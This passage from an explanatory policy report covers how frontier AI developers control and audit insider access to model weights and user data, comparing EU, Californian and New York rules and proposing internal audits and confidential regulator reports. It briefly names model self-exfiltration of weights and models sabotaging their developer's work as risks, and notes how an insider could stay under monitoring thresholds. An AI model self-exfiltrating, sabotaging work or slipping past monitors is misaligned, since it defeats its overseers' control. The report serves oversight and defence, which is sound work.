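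With such a system, fewer employees might read private messages. But the system would itself have insider access to a very large number of those messages, and an employee who could direct it might use it to look for one person. If the employee asked it to find everyone who had discussed a particular lawsuit, the conversation log might show only that the system had opened some conversations, as it normally does. The log would need to name the employee and record the request, as it would if the employee had searched the conversations directly.

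## Who outside the company checks these controls?

An outsider can check a developer's controls on insiders by reading the company's description of them, or by examining the approvals and logs. Lund, the security officer at Tamm's company, could truthfully write that every read of a checkpoint needs an approval. A regulator who read only that sentence would not learn about the test job that ran on a machine its approval did not cover. By late 2026, most rules for AI developers gave outsiders a description but did not require anyone outside the company to examine the approvals and logs.

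### The European code of practice

The European Union has the most detailed rules. Its AI Act places duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models, and a code of practice published in July 2025 sets out one way to meet them. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies may choose another way. The duties began on 2 August 2025. The European Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026 by requesting information, demanding access to models or ordering recalls.

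The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the code for the most advanced models, requires each signatory to define a "Security Goal" that names the attackers its protections should stop. The goal must include "insider threats", which are hostile operations by "humans, AI models, and/or AI systems" with access to sensitive resources. The examples include senior managers and senior researchers. Accidental leaks of a model also count as insider threats.

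This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, which leaves out almost everyone who can reach systems that process weights. Anthropic, which has signed the code, could argue that its goal still includes insiders without such access, or that the code lets companies phase in protections as their models become more capable. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these companies, would have to decide whether that is enough.

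For weights that a company has not released, the measures that bear most directly on insiders are to:

- keep "a secure internal registry of all devices and locations" that store weights;
- raise an alert if someone copies weights to a device the company does not manage;
- authorise only the people and software that need access, and check this at least every six months;
- run background checks on employees and contractors who might get access;
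- carry out "periodic personnel integrity testing".

A company may replace any of these with an alternative that achieves the same objective, if it justifies the change to the AI Office.

The registry would help an auditor find stray copies, such as the one Tamm's company made for its staff chatbot. The six-monthly check would catch a contractor who left in May and still had access in October. The NSA planned to check its own list more often, every week. The six-monthly check would not catch an engineer who had permission to read a checkpoint and sent it to a private drive. The chapter does not expressly require companies to log each read of the weights or compare those reads with approvals.

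When a company puts a model on the market, it must give the AI Office a report describing "all security mitigations implemented". It may redact the report only where national-security law requires. The report must also include any available findings from outside security reviewers, as far as confidentiality agreements allow. But the chapter calls for outside reviews only "if internal expertise is inadequate" and "as appropriate", so a company that considers its own staff competent can argue that it doesn't need them.

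The AI Office can ask for evidence that a company follows the code, but it is not obliged to. Its power to request information would probably let it obtain a sample of approvals and log entries. The report is also poorly timed for checking insiders, who may have had access to the model for weeks or months before it is due.

The experts who led the drafting of the chapter wrote in 2025 that the AI Office's staff were exceptional but "not many", and recommended expanding its AI safety unit to 100 people. They expected these rules to cover only about 5 to 15 companies. With so few companies, even a small team could reconcile one month of records of access to model weights at each.

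Companies must also report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the "(self-)exfiltration of model weights", within five days of learning that their model was involved. The chapter defines exfiltration as access or transfer by the model itself or by "an unauthorised actor". Read literally, this definition might exclude the engineer with the private drive, because she is an authorised user who misused her access. But the chapter also says that its terms should be interpreted according to their purpose, which is a good reason to include her.

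### State laws in the United States

California's governor approved *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that build the largest models and have revenues above $500 million. Each must publish a "frontier AI framework" describing its approach to catastrophic risks.

Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, lists what the framework must describe, including how the company protects unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". This covers an insider such as Tamm as well as a foreign hacker. It applies to copying or altering weights, but not to using an unreleased model for private ends. Such use would come under a separate item on catastrophic risk from internal use, if the harm could be serious enough. The company must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services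 summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use "every three months or pursuant to another reasonable schedule".

As Delaney and colleagues point out, the law sets no minimum standard for the plan. A company could comply by accurately describing weak controls. However, according to a California Legislature analysis, companies must "write, implement, comply with" and publish the framework. If a framework promises that a second employee will approve every request for weights, a week of unapproved access would break the law. This makes published promises more valuable to outsiders, but it also encourages companies to write vague ones, such as a promise to "restrict access to authorised staff", which are much harder to break.

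No outsider has to test whether the company keeps its promises. The framework must describe how the company uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but this doesn't require the company to have them inspect its logs. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, but would first need a reason to suspect one. According to ZwillGen, another law firm, companies may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

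The law also protects certain employees who report violations, and the attorney general may be most likely to learn of a violation from their reports. Tips exposed the misuse at Google and Anthropic.

The company might never have to report a theft of weights to the state. SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), theft of weights or unauthorised access to them counts as such an incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". This part of the definition would not apply if an engineer copied a checkpoint and nobody had yet used it to hurt anyone.

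New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Delaney and colleagues describe the Act's text as "substantially identical" to California's, so it also relies on a published framework and summaries of risk from internal use, and sets no minimum standard. The maximum penalties are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

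Illinois SB 315 goes further, calling for annual independent audits from 2028. How much these could reveal about insiders depends on their scope. A fully independent auditor might only confirm that a company has a policy on access to weights and staff to run it, which would not reveal the test job on the wrong machine. An auditor would find that job by choosing a month without warning, obtaining the approvals and the log directly from the systems that hold them, and reconciling the two.

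These controls are also hard to judge from public documents. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, modelled a typical developer from published safety frameworks, risk reports and laws. These sources covered access controls and monitoring at length, but did not identify who writes the access policy or who is responsible for the regular summaries of risk. Companies may well have people in these roles.

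The missing policy owner matters because whoever changes the rules also changes what reconciliation counts as an exception. If someone at Tamm's company had changed the rules to let test jobs run on any machine, the exception on 12 October would have been a match, although the risk would have been the same. Carlucci and colleagues add that reviewers who look at changes one at a time may not notice how much the rules have changed overall. An outside auditor should ask for the history of the access policy, including who approved each change.

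### Voluntary promises

In September 2026 several developers promised to give outsiders more access. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that third-party evaluators work inside AI companies, and committed Anthropic to this. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026).

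On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). NDTV Profit noted that the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable.

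Embedded evaluators might see more than any regulator does, but an evaluator measuring a model's hacking skills has no particular reason to ask who copied a checkpoint. The accord's external auditor seems closer to what is needed. In both cases the company can decide how much to show, and an evaluator with an account on its systems becomes another insider whose access someone has to log.

The rules and promises that apply by January 2027 compare as follows:

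| Source | Duty on insider access | Outside checker | Evidence the checker sees | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | protect weights from insiders and report the measures | AI Office | company's description, almost unredacted; more on request | under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | describe protection of unreleased weights and follow the description | attorney general; Office of Emergency Services receives summaries | published framework and summaries | $1 million per violation |
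| New York RAISE Act | substantially the same | attorney general | published framework and summaries | $1 million, then $3 million |
| White House accord | have internal controls and an external auditor | the auditor | depends on the company's agreement with the auditor | none in law |
| Pledges on embedded evaluators | admit outside evaluators | the evaluators | depends on the company's agreement with them | none in law |

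None of the three legal regimes requires anyone outside the company to examine logs or approvals. Regulators could demand these records in an investigation, but a developer could go for years without an outsider comparing the logs with the approvals. The EU chapter and SB 53 focus on weights and catastrophic risks, and neither sets out checks on staff who read users' conversations. Those checks are mainly a matter for privacy law.

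### How an internal audit function would work

In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) found little evidence that outside assurance at AI developers went beyond particular technical claims to cover the whole organisation's controls. They examine how a developer could set up an internal audit function, a team inside the organisation that tests its controls and reports to the board instead of to the managers who run them. Banks and listed companies commonly have one.

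The EU code gives companies a reason to create such a team. Signatories must make someone responsible for assuring the board, or a similar independent body, that the company manages its risks adequately. The code suggests a head of internal audit, supported by an internal audit team "or equivalent" and by outside assurance where appropriate.

Gomez and colleagues divide the possible work into three levels:

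- **The model:** whether tests of its dangerous abilities are sound and its safeguards work.
- **The systems around it:** access controls, logging, monitoring, protection of weights and response to incidents.
- **Governance:** who may approve a release, who can override a safety rule, and what the board is told.

Insider access belongs mainly to the second level, but a governance audit would show who can change the access policy. Governance alone is not enough. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, a credit-reporting company that in 2017 had documented risk registers and procedures but had not fixed a known software flaw, which attackers exploited.

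The strength of the auditor's conclusion depends on what evidence the company provides. Suppose that an internal auditor at Tamm's company reviews access to weights in October. The paper's four kinds of evidence would lead to different conclusions:

| Kind of evidence | Example | What the auditor could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | access policy and organisation chart | the company requires approval, and Lund is responsible for it |
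| Procedural | instructions for the nightly reconciliation | the check is designed to compare machines as well as people |
| Operational | interview with Lund and her file of past exceptions | she says that she resolves exceptions within two days |
| Technical | October's approvals and access log | nobody has investigated the read on node 47 |

An auditor who saw only the first two could say that the control was well designed but not that it worked. Professional standards let auditors give "limited assurance" when they lack evidence, and Gomez and colleagues say auditors should then explain how the missing evidence affects their conclusions. A board told only "no problems found" could easily mistake limited assurance for the stronger kind.

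Gomez and colleagues rate technical evidence, which includes logs and model weights, as the most sensitive kind. An auditor checking access needs logs showing who read checkpoint 87-F, on which machine and under which approval, but does not need to open the checkpoint. The logs are still sensitive because they would show a thief where the weights are and who can reach them. The auditor could read the logs in a "clean room", a computer that has no outside connection, prevents data export and records everything the auditor does.

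### Independence and technical knowledge

A company can staff the audit team with its own employees, hire an outside firm, or combine the two. Gomez and colleagues describe the trade-offs.

Auditors employed by the company know its systems and already work within its security, but outsiders may suspect them of going easy on their employer. An engineer who moves to the audit team would also need to wait before auditing controls she helped build. An outside firm looks more independent and has more practice at running audits, but it knows less about how the systems work and must either take sensitive information outside the company or accept a narrower audit. It may also hope to sell the company other services.

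The paper favours an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists. It warns that the two groups may duplicate work or be unclear about who is responsible for a finding, but the arrangement suits audits of access to weights. Matching approvals with log entries takes ordinary computer-audit skills, so an outsider can do it without knowing how to train a model. Finding a route that bypasses the log is much harder for an outsider. An employee could therefore list every program and account that can reach the weights, and the outsider could choose which days to test and do the matching. The outsider should still check that list against the system's settings.

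An outside review achieves less if the reviewer sees only the company's answers. METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk that its models might sabotage its work. According to Gomez and colleagues, METR relied mainly on the company's responses to a detailed list of assumptions and did not inspect the sensitive evidence behind them. A review like this can expose weak reasoning, but it would probably miss a wrong answer that the company believed.

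The audit team also has to decide how often to audit. Yearly audits are normal for high-risk areas in other industries, but Gomez and colleagues report that major AI models were appearing about every 110 days. They suggest continuous auditing for controls such as access, which would mean having software reconcile the log every night. The software then has to be audited too, and a yearly review could do this by planting a few unapproved reads and checking whether the software finds them.

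The yearly review also depends on how long the company keeps its logs. The paper gives an invented example of an audit finding in which staff had deleted data under the normal retention rule before investigators needed it. If Tamm's company deleted its access log after 90 days, an annual auditor could test only about a quarter of the year. Google needed much older records to trace Ding's first upload.

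### Confidential reports to regulators

Delaney and colleagues propose that developers send regulators a confidential annex on insider threats, separate from their reports on misbehaving AI models. It would include:

- the rules for access and the approximate number of employees and contractors who can query a model, fine-tune it or read its weights;
- the number who can use versions with fewer safety filters;
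- how the company monitors access, and whether it logs every interaction;
- controls such as approval by several people and limits on transfers;
- security violations, whether or not anyone meant harm;
- results of tests that simulate an insider working with a foreign intelligence service.

The developer would update its reports at least every three months. It would have to send an update within 14 days if new evidence undermined its argument that a model was safe to use internally.

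A regulator would learn much from the annex that companies do not publish, such as how many people can reach the weights. But most of it would still be the company's own description. Delaney and colleagues ask whether interactions are logged but do not ask for the logs. They acknowledge that reporting is useful only if regulators can assess what they receive.

Their reason for confidentiality is that a malicious insider could exploit details of access rules, monitoring and vetting. They add that, for the same reason, companies rarely publish the results of penetration tests, in which hired testers try to break into a system. The argument is strong for some details. If Tamm knew how much outgoing data would set off an alert, she could stay just below that amount. A foreign agency that knew which employees can copy weights without a second person's approval would know whom to bribe.

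The case for secrecy is weaker for other details, because an insider already knows much of what the annex would hide. Tamm knows how she requests access and who approves it, and Anthropic's technical staff can read its unredacted risk reports. Keeping such details from the public therefore does more to stop an outsider from recruiting an insider than to stop an insider from acting alone.

The main objection is that the public cannot check a secret report, or tell whether the regulator has checked it. Secrecy limited the number of people who could have noticed the NSA's mistake in its reports to the surveillance court about the alert list, though it did not cause the mistake. A regulator that filed the report without checking it would be no better able to notice such a mistake than the court was.

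The details can stay secret while the results of checking them become public. The Justice Department's Inspector General published the number of FBI searches that reviewers had examined, and the faults they found, without revealing what anyone had searched for. An AI developer could publish similar figures once a year:

| Figure for the year (invented) | Number |
|---|---|
| Requests for access to weights | 640 |
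| Requests refused | 31 |
| Logged reads of weights | 52,000 |
| Reads with no matching approval | 18 |
| Of those, explained by other records | 15 |
| Of those, confirmed violations | 2 |
| Of those, still unexplained | 1 |

This table would show the public that somebody had reconciled the log and that one read remained unexplained, without revealing much to a thief. Some figures need more care. A thief could use the average time taken to investigate an exception, for instance, to work out how long he had to get away.

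The figures would be much more credible if the regulator, or an auditor it trusted, had recalculated some of them from the approvals and logs and published how many months it had tested. The company could also publish a cryptographic commitment to the annex on the day it sent the annex to the regulator. If a theft came to light three years later, investigators could verify that nobody had changed the annex since, though not that it had been true.
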